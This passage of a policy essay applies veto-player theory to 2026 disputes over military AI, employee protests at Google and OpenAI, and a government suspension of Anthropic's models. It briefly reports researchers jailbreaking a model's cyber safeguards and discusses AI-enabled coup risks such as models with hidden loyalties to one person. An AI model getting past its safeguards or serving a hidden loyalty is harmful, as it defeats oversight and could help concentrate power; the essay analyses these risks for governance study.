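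A limit of "all lawful uses" is only as strict as existing law, and a presidential veto could keep Congress from tightening that law. Anthropic's terms would have restrained the Pentagon in the meantime, but they were set by an unelected private company. A law that set stricter limits would be better than either, if Congress could pass one.

### Whether Anthropic was a veto player

As a rough guess, Anthropic's terms were at about 7 and "all lawful uses" at about 9 on the earlier line from 0 (no military use of a model) to 10 (unrestricted use). If 7 was Anthropic's ideal point and 9 was the Pentagon's, they could not have agreed to replace the existing terms with anything in between. Anthropic therefore had a real veto over changing the terms for Claude, as long as the government didn't use the Defense Production Act to override it.

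Anthropic had no such veto over the Pentagon's use of AI in general. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth's January order required the lawful-use clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted the clause. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He had a motive to criticise a rival that had just won his company's customer, but outsiders can't easily check whether he was right.

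Replacing Claude still took the Pentagon, a large and determined customer, at least six months. In early March its chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Claude. On September 10, about a week after that period ended, Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the rest was due to follow by October. Unit 8200 reportedly needed far less time to take its recordings off Microsoft's servers.

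Anthropic's bargaining power depended on how bad it would be for the Pentagon to switch to a rival. If switching had been as bad as losing half a step on the line, the Pentagon would have accepted 8.5 or above to keep Claude, and switched if Anthropic insisted on anything lower. Anthropic could have held the Pentagon at 7 only if switching had been worse than losing two steps. That might have been so if Claude had been far better than its competitors, or if the other leading developers had insisted on the same two prohibitions.

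As far as outsiders can tell, the refusal affected which company supplied the Pentagon more than it affected Pentagon policy. It may have delayed the two prohibited uses by some months, if the Pentagon wanted them and had no other model ready. It also made the terms of military AI contracts a public issue. Without the refusal, OpenAI might not have obtained even a weak safety layer.

The designation also made refusing more damaging. In the basic model, a player that refuses keeps the status quo, but Anthropic lost its contract, and the label threatened its business with other companies. It told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, while the July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million. The government had other ways to hurt Anthropic too, as it showed in June with an order that led the company to switch off two models.

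Contractors may also do more than the designation requires. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department gave an assurance that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But after the ruling on the other designation, lawyers writing in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious company may find that simpler than keeping Claude out of only some projects.

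Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. If other developers expect that, they will be more likely to accept the demands, and the number of developers will matter less. Lin's ruling reduces that pressure, but it does not affect the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

### Promising to pause

A developer that objects to military use can withhold its own model, but developers that want a slowdown have no way to stop those that object from continuing to train.

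In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development in some circumstances even if its competitors did not. In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and some people who want AI to develop faster.

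If a developer pauses alone for six months while a rival three months behind keeps working, the rival will catch up halfway through the pause and then have the most capable systems. A developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals could reasonably conclude that pausing alone would make things worse, but every developer can tell itself this, including the careless ones.

A pause by one company could still prevent some harm. If its next model might escape control or help someone build a weapon, not training it removes one source of danger, even if rivals create others. A pause also gives the company time for safety work on its own systems. The case for keeping the commitment is therefore strongest when a developer is well ahead, since no one else could soon build an equally dangerous model.

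The February decision also shows how weak a self-imposed veto is. Anthropic could withdraw its promise without the agreement of any regulator or competitor. If a company can cancel a commitment by itself, others can learn from the commitment what the company currently intends, but they have little protection if the company changes its mind.

A joint slowdown avoids the competitive problem but needs everyone who matters to join. If four developers each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all four would agree only 41% of the time. In practice their decisions would depend on one another, since a developer that refuses to pause alone might readily pause if the other three did. This makes a conditional promise ("we will pause if you will") much more attractive than an unconditional one, because the developer making it gives up nothing if the others refuse. But such a promise only works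 if the developers can talk to one another and check that nobody is cheating.

### The antitrust suit

Those conversations are legally risky. American antitrust law generally allows a company to decide on its own to produce less, but forbids competitors from agreeing to do so. On September 18, 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, whose leaders had publicly supported slowing AI development. The subscribers allege that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

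Executives' public support for a slowdown is weak evidence that their companies agreed to one. Each executive might sincerely want everyone to slow down but not intend to go first. The subscribers would also struggle to show what they had lost if the companies all kept training at full speed. Even if the suit fails, it could discourage a slowdown, because company lawyers will probably advise executives to say less about slowing down.

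The law has a sensible purpose, because companies that agree to delay better products can charge more for the old ones. Four leading developers could also present a cartel as a safety measure, especially if they persuaded the government to hold back smaller rivals too. Outsiders might struggle to tell a slowdown meant to prevent a catastrophe from one meant to protect profits.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. They may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can probably share methods for testing models without much legal risk, but agreeing on when to stop training is close to what the law forbids. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust experts who answered the business group's question opposed a formal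 exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A waiver would make the government another party that must consent to a joint slowdown. At present, private plaintiffs and courts can obstruct a slowdown even if every developer wants one, and the waiver would replace that uncertainty with a single official decision. It would not oblige anyone to slow down. A developer at 10 on the earlier line from a complete halt to unlimited training could attend every meeting and still refuse to change its position, and its rivals would then have little reason to stop.

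## Recorded cases: employees

A government can replace one developer with another, but every developer needs employees to build its models. Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* treats these employees as a third veto player over military AI in the United States, alongside their managers and the government. When Belfield wrote it in 2020, few prominent American AI organisations were working on lethal autonomous weapons, but the government and some managers wanted more of them to do so. They seem to have thought the decision was theirs alone, he suggests, and were unprepared when a large group of staff objected.

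With only three veto players, Belfield's argument depends more on Tsebelis's other two conditions, distance (which Belfield calls a lack of congruence) and cohesion. Managers and government could have agreed on more military work, but many employees wanted less than either, so the staff's veto added a further constraint. The staff were also cohesive, because AI researchers went to the same few conferences and broadly agreed about the ethics of their work. Belfield expected their distance from the government to last, but he was less sure that they would stay united as the field grew.

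No constitution gives employees a veto, so theirs rests on bargaining power, which Belfield defines as the ability to inflict losses on the other side if the two fail to agree, while limiting one's own. Skilled AI workers were scarce, with estimates of their number worldwide ranging from about 22,000 to 300,000, and people with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Some were also willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power".

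Belfield also listed what could weaken them. Universities were training more people, companies might move from research to routine work that needed less skill, and non-disclosure agreements limited what employees could say in public.

### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, as part of Project Maven. The contract became public the following March. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it and at least a dozen resigned, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On June 1, 2018, the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

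Google's workforce was then about 85,000, so roughly 5% had signed. The company could presumably have found enough willing engineers among the other 95% to carry on, so the staff were not a veto player in the strict sense. They could, however, make the contract cost more than it was worth. If a contract would bring in $10 million of profit but drive away 50 engineers who each cost $1 million to replace, management should drop it. If the contract were worth $200 million, or if refusing it risked a government penalty of that size, 50 resignations would not be enough to justify dropping it.

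Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data company, took over as the main contractor soon afterwards, and the ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Palantir was Belfield's example of a company that could safely ignore public opinion, because it sells to large clients rather than consumers.

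The protest kept Google out of some military work for several years. In June 2018 Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and in October it withdrew from the bidding for the Pentagon's multibillion-dollar JEDI cloud contract. But the company kept the option of returning. Its principles said it would keep working with militaries in other ways (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). An email to the petition's signers quoted Greene as saying that Google would not pursue similar contracts (Bloomberg, *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts*, 2018), but sources told The Intercept (2018) that it had not committed to forgoing other military AI work.

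Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. In the new text, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together (Fortune, 2025). By then Google had returned to defence work, with a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. It later supplied its Gemini models to a platform for three million Pentagon personnel.

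Google's internal checks still stopped some projects. The company left a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Two months later, it agreed to supply Gemini for classified military work.

### OpenAI's board, staff and main investor

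OpenAI's employees had much more power over their company in November 2023, and they used it to bring back their chief executive. A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive without asking investors. On November 17 four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and provided its computing power, learned of the decision only shortly before the announcement.

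Three days later Microsoft said it would hire Altman to lead a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned and reinstated him. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, signed too. Late on November 21 the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of those four directors gave up their seats.

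Altman could not return without the board's consent, so the board formally had a veto throughout, but the default outcome changed. When the directors voted to remove him, they presumably expected OpenAI to carry on under somebody else. By November 20, the alternative to reinstating him was that OpenAI would lose almost all its staff and most of the expertise would go to Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. A board that preferred this outcome could have held out. One director, Helen Toner, had reportedly said that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission.

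The employees could veto running OpenAI without Altman, but only as a group. The company could have replaced any one of them, or probably any 50, but not 700 within a week.

Microsoft had no vote and no seat on the board. It could have tried to withhold computing power, and OpenAI had no other large cloud provider at the time, but that would also have hurt Microsoft, whose own products relied on OpenAI's models. Offering jobs to OpenAI's staff did Microsoft much less harm. The staff held the practical veto, and the offer made their threat to resign credible because Microsoft already had the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Without the offer, many might still have resigned, but they would have had to find another employer with enough computing power for all of them.

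They probably signed for financial reasons as well as out of loyalty to Altman. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale might have fallen through without him. The board had been set up to put the company's mission ahead of such interests.

The episode complicates the view that employees are a check on concentrated power. Google's employees had opposed management, but OpenAI's sided with the chief executive against the board, the only body that could dismiss him. A chief executive whose staff will leave with him is very hard to remove, whether or not the board is right. Whether this was a good outcome at OpenAI depends on whether the board was right about Altman, and it did not fully explain its reasons at the time.

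### Letters and resignations in 2026

On April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai asking him to refuse classified military work. Over 20 directors and vice presidents were among them (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). The employees warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). They also argued that Google could not see what happened on classified networks, so it would have to trust the Pentagon to respect any limits (The Next Web, *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*).

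Google made the deal that same week. The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", and Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" (Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). The contract says that Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts think the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to comply. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own safety settings (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

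About 1,000 employees eventually signed the letter, out of a workforce that had grown to roughly 190,000. That is about half a percent, a tenth of the share that opposed Maven.

| Case | Share of staff who signed | Who could replace what they withheld | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 5% | Palantir, for the Pentagon | Google left; Maven continued |
| OpenAI, removal of Altman, 2023 | Over 90% | Nobody, at short notice | The board gave way |
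| Google, classified work, 2026 | About 0.5% | Other Google staff; seven other companies | Google signed |

Fewer Google employees may have objected this time, but management had also made it harder for them to organise. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it to them. The share who signed the letter against it, half a percent, therefore probably understates how many would have objected had they known.

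Employees also had more reason to fear for their jobs, which left them poorly placed to threaten to quit. In July, 4,500 Google workers signed a petition for protection against layoffs (ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026)), more than four times as many as had opposed the Pentagon deal.

Refusing had also become riskier for Google, because the Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for turning down similar terms. Google's managers had to weigh staff objections against a possible penalty. A refusal by Google would not have left the Pentagon short of suppliers. Google was one of eight companies in the classified-network agreements that the Pentagon announced on May 1, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

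In Belfield's model, change is harder when veto players are further apart. By 2026 Google's managers had moved towards the government and away from many of their staff. If the staff had still been a veto player, agreeing to more military work should have been at least as hard as in 2018. Policy moved anyway, so by 2026 the staff had influence over Google's military contracts but no veto.

OpenAI's employees got a little more. After the company signed its own Pentagon deal in February, some employees objected, at least one senior employee resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman publicly apologised and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of the contract. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms seemed to include a contractual guarantee against some kinds of domestic mass surveillance, which Google's lacked, but cautioned that OpenAI had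 published only a small part of its contract. It is hard to say how much of this the staff achieved, since the boycott threatened revenue directly. Protesters at Microsoft also got a partial result in 2025, with help from a press investigation.

Several people left Google over its military work, apparently without changing the contract. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, spent two months trying to stop it. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he appealed to senior colleagues, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and drafted a framework of limits for government contracts that he says nobody evaluated. He anticipates the objection that the Pentagon would have refused his framework anyway. That seems likely, given how it had treated Anthropic, but Google would then at least have stayed out of the contract. A Google director also resigned in June (Collins 2026, *Google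 Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*).

Two more DeepMind employees resigned in October. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, by taking sick leave and holiday. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, thought Google's oversight of military uses was inadequate.

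A resignation also removes an objector from the company. If the people most opposed to military work keep leaving, the next military contract will meet less resistance from the employees who remain.

Some DeepMind staff in London voted in May to seek a union (Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*), and on November 12 two unions asked a British government body to order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a union officer who accused management of refusing "to come to the table". Google said it had acted in good faith. The ballot would cover 1,000 to 1,200 people, and the organisers want staff to have a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that helps governments kill civilians indiscriminately (Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*).

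Winning the ballot would not give Google staff a right to refuse work on a project. British law makes an employer bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and holidays, so the union could probably negotiate over anything else only if Google agreed. An individual right to refuse would let staff avoid work they objected to, but they would be less able to block a project, because Google could give the work to a colleague or to an office in another country. If enough of the 1,000 researchers took part, a strike would be more like the threat at OpenAI.

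### If AI does the work

Managers who can replace employees with AI may no longer need to persuade them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this removes one of the oldest limits on power, the need for many people's cooperation. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a few leaders may be able to seize control of a country without their help. The main risks it identifies are AI systems built to be loyal to one person, hidden loyalties that others cannot detect, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems. A head of state or the head of an AI company could exploit any of these.

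According to CSIS, many technology companies report that AI agents already do most of their software development under human engineers' supervision. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps used the Maven software to match the performance of the best targeting team of the Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the original team.

Suppose each member of a targeting team independently has a 1% chance of objecting to an unlawful order strongly enough to tell someone outside. In a team of 2,000, somebody almost certainly would. The chance falls to 18% in a team of 20, and whoever picks the team can lower that chance further by choosing the 20 most loyal people.

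The share of work that AI does is a poor measure of employees' power to stop a company. If AI writes 90% of the code but the company cannot finish a model without the people who do the rest, those people can still stop it, and each may be harder to replace than before. But the company has fewer people to win over, so it can offer each of them more. With $100 million to spend on loyalty, it could offer about $143,000 each to 700 people, or $20 million each to five.

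Employees' influence at Google also declined before AI could replace most of its researchers. Competitors, layoffs and the threat of government retaliation explain much of the decline. AI contributed partly because an employer that expects to need fewer engineers soon has less reason to give way to the ones it has. OpenAI apologised in 2026, when AI was already writing a great deal of code, so staff still had some influence then.

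AI systems could also refuse in place of people. Davidson and colleagues recommend training models not to help with coups. In some ways a model would be a better objector than a soldier, because nobody can bribe it or threaten its family. But thousands of copies of one model amount to a single veto player, since they all refuse or comply together. An operator that retrains the model to comply removes all the objectors at once. Removing human objectors usually takes longer and is harder to hide. The Google contract shows that a trained refusal may offer little protection when the developer has agreed to change it on request.

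Whistleblowing needs fewer people than a strike. Overruling OpenAI's board took about 700 employees, but a single engineer can reveal a secret project. A whistleblower is not a blocker, because someone else must act on the information. But overseers who cannot see inside a company may have no other way to learn what it is doing.

Legal agreements already discourage employees from speaking out. Liguori told the BBC that she was in principle barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"). She spoke anyway, reasoning that stating facts is not criticism. Other DeepMind staff have complained about legally binding limits on what they can say publicly (Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). California's SB 53 protects some employees of large developers who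 report catastrophic risks, but it would do little for an engineer who objects to a lawful military contract.

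## Recorded cases: governments

A government may need only one official to stop a project, whereas employees need large numbers. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter that led it to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. He withdrew the restrictions 18 days later. During the same weeks, the Trump administration started to influence which organisations could use new models first.

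### The June shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which is better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work, through the Project Glasswing programme. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with dangerous cyber tasks.

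People soon found jailbreaks, or ways past those safeguards. On release day, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, wrote that his team had built one within a few hours of getting access and, with two more days of work, had extended it to some malicious multi-step tasks (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*). Researchers at Amazon found another method, which got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

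Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, the Wall Street Journal reported. Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic and also develops its own AI models, so it had more than one interest in how the officials responded.

David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, wrote that the White House had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to patch Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. Politico also reported that Amodei resisted requests to take the model off the market, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic's published timeline mentions no such request. If Sacks is right, officials tried persuasion first and used their legal powers only when it failed.

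The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It barred the company from giving either model to any foreign national anywhere without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Newstimes (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that also represented a customer suing over the order.

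Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. American customers lost access even though they had done nothing to cause this and the letter did not forbid serving them. The letter therefore stopped far more use than its wording required. A company that already verified nationality could have kept serving its American customers.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order, and a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It later reported that eight other models, some much weaker, could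 produce the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

These points count against the order but are not conclusive. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and covered only what Amazon had found. The British team's jailbreak was separate and seems to have gone further, so officials had some reason to doubt the safeguards even if Amazon's example was minor.

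On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests from people writing and debugging code. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the department needed to bar every foreign user.

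In his June 30 letter, Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The letter also listed the company's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that the letter does not define either condition or promise the company a hearing.

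### Who could block and who could restore

Lutnick relied on two grounds in export-control law, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department send a company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will obtain the item.

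Both grounds are open to challenge. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also told companies, in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern.

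Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision to block the models "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other department had to approve it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter does not need their formal agreement. Blocking the models was therefore procedurally easier than licensing their use.

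| Actor | Power to stop the models | Power to restore them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could switch them off at any time | None while the order stood |
| Commerce Secretary | Could require a licence by letter | Could withdraw the letter or exempt chosen users |
| State, Defense and Energy departments | Not needed for the letter | A say in licence applications |
| Amazon | Could stop offering them on its own cloud | None |
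| Federal courts | None without a case | Could set the order aside |
| Congress | Could pass a law | Could pass a law, subject to the president's veto |

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they ask whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out and, more basically, who in the administration could restore access.

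Only one of the outside checks led to a formal challenge. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge decided whether the order was lawful, so Commerce can use the same power again without a precedent against it. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the first final ruling came almost six months after the designation, so a restriction lasting 18 days can easily end before a court rules on it.

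In the shutdown, Lutnick, as the overseer, could act alone because Congress had passed a broad law eight years earlier, whereas the overseers in the earlier examples had to agree on a correction and could not. His decision was then hard to overturn, as in Moe and Howell's model of presidents who act first, because the president would probably have vetoed any bill to reverse it.

### A voluntary order

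Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out compulsory approval. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, and made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could do three things:

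- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model
- work with the government to choose those partners

The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models, so Fried's description of the order as a requirement is too strong. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists weaknesses of a voluntary scheme: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

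But the promise covers only what that section of the order authorises. Commerce's export powers come from the 2018 act, and the order elsewhere preserves departments' existing legal authority. Lutnick could therefore send his letter without contradicting the order's text. Under a separate clause, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not have sued under the order.

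Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. This is probably right about a formal system, but the administration may not need one if developers expect an export-control letter when they do not cooperate. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

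OpenAI was the first to face that choice. On June 26 it announced GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress. The company said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", as quoted by the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch.

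OpenAI could have refused to wait, since no order applied to GPT-5.6. The model's limited preview lasted at least 12 days, while Anthropic's models had been offline for 18. If a day of delay is as bad as a day of shutdown, and waiting removes any risk of a shutdown, a developer should wait only if the chance of a shutdown is above two-thirds (12/18). But losing a service that customers already rely on is worse than getting it late. If a day of shutdown is three times as bad as a day of delay, the developer should wait whenever the chance is above 22%. Two weeks after the Anthropic letter, OpenAI might well have thought the chance was higher than that.

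One use of later correction had, in effect, produced something like prior consent. New American frontier models had by default been released unless an official objected, but GPT-5.6 was limited to a partial release until officials agreed to a wider one. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the executive order was an involuntary approval system from the start. The order's text alone doesn't support that reading, but the treatment of the first two developers does.

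### Who chooses the first users

Before June, developers decided who got early access to their most powerful models. Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar group called Daybreak. Lutnick's June 26 letter instead came with a list of organisations that could have Mythos 5 without a licence. He reserved the right to change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

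On July 17 CNBC reported that the administration was extending this control to future models. Its story, reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two people familiar with the matter. One said developers would need explicit government approval for each partner. CNBC also reported that officials would make these choices through Gold Eagle, a programme the administration had launched that week.

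The White House (2026) instead describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse where government and industry collect reports of software flaws, decide which are most urgent and coordinate the repairs. The announcement does not mention choosing who may use a model, and Executive Order 14409 also covers the clearinghouse and the choice of trusted partners in separate sections. Protect Democracy, which is seeking government records on these decisions, notes in *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) that Gold Eagle rests on no new statutory authority. The White House likewise says the programme uses existing powers.

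A White House official denied CNBC's account. The official said that the government does not approve releases, that all testing is voluntary and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

That denial is hard to accept for June, because Commerce decided by letter who could have Mythos 5, and OpenAI said publicly that it had limited GPT-5.6 because the government asked. The denial is more plausible as a statement about formal policy, since OpenAI did technically agree. CNBC's claim about a standing rule for later models is weaker, because it depends on anonymous sources and the official description of Gold Eagle does not support it. The administration might have used the clearinghouse's members as a convenient list of partners without giving the clearinghouse any power to approve them.

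There are good reasons for the government to have a say. A model that finds software flaws is most useful to defenders if they get it before attackers do, and officials may know better than a developer which banks, hospitals or power companies are most exposed. The earlier arrangement was also not very democratic, since a private company decided which organisations got a powerful tool first. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a clear and fair statutory process.

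But an all-or-nothing veto restrains a government that wants a model for itself, and the power to choose the model's users removes that restraint. Suppose a model is worth 10 to a government for its own use, and keeping it from a political opponent is worth 4. If the government can only approve or block the model for everyone, blocking it gains 4 and loses 10, so it approves. If it can approve users one at a time, it can use the model itself and deny it to the opponent, gaining 14.

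According to the Congressional Research Service, the US president signed a memorandum on June 5 telling national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to their staff. When Anthropic switched everything off on June 12, federal agencies lost Mythos 5 too. Two weeks later they were among the first to get it back, while Fable 5 was still unavailable to the public.

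The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It has no evidence that this happened. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that an administration could demand concessions from developers in return for approval, first reasonable safety conditions and then conditions on what a model may say. A developer in dispute with the Pentagon over military use would also know that another part of the same government could hold up its next release.

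The shutdown revealed the executive as a new veto player over the public release of American models. Its veto could restrain a reckless developer, and it acted within three days, which no legislature could have done. But the veto adds no protection against misuse by the executive itself, which also uses the models. Letting officials choose the users increases that danger, because it gives them more control over who else has comparable tools. Developers' own choices used to be a partial, imperfect check on this.

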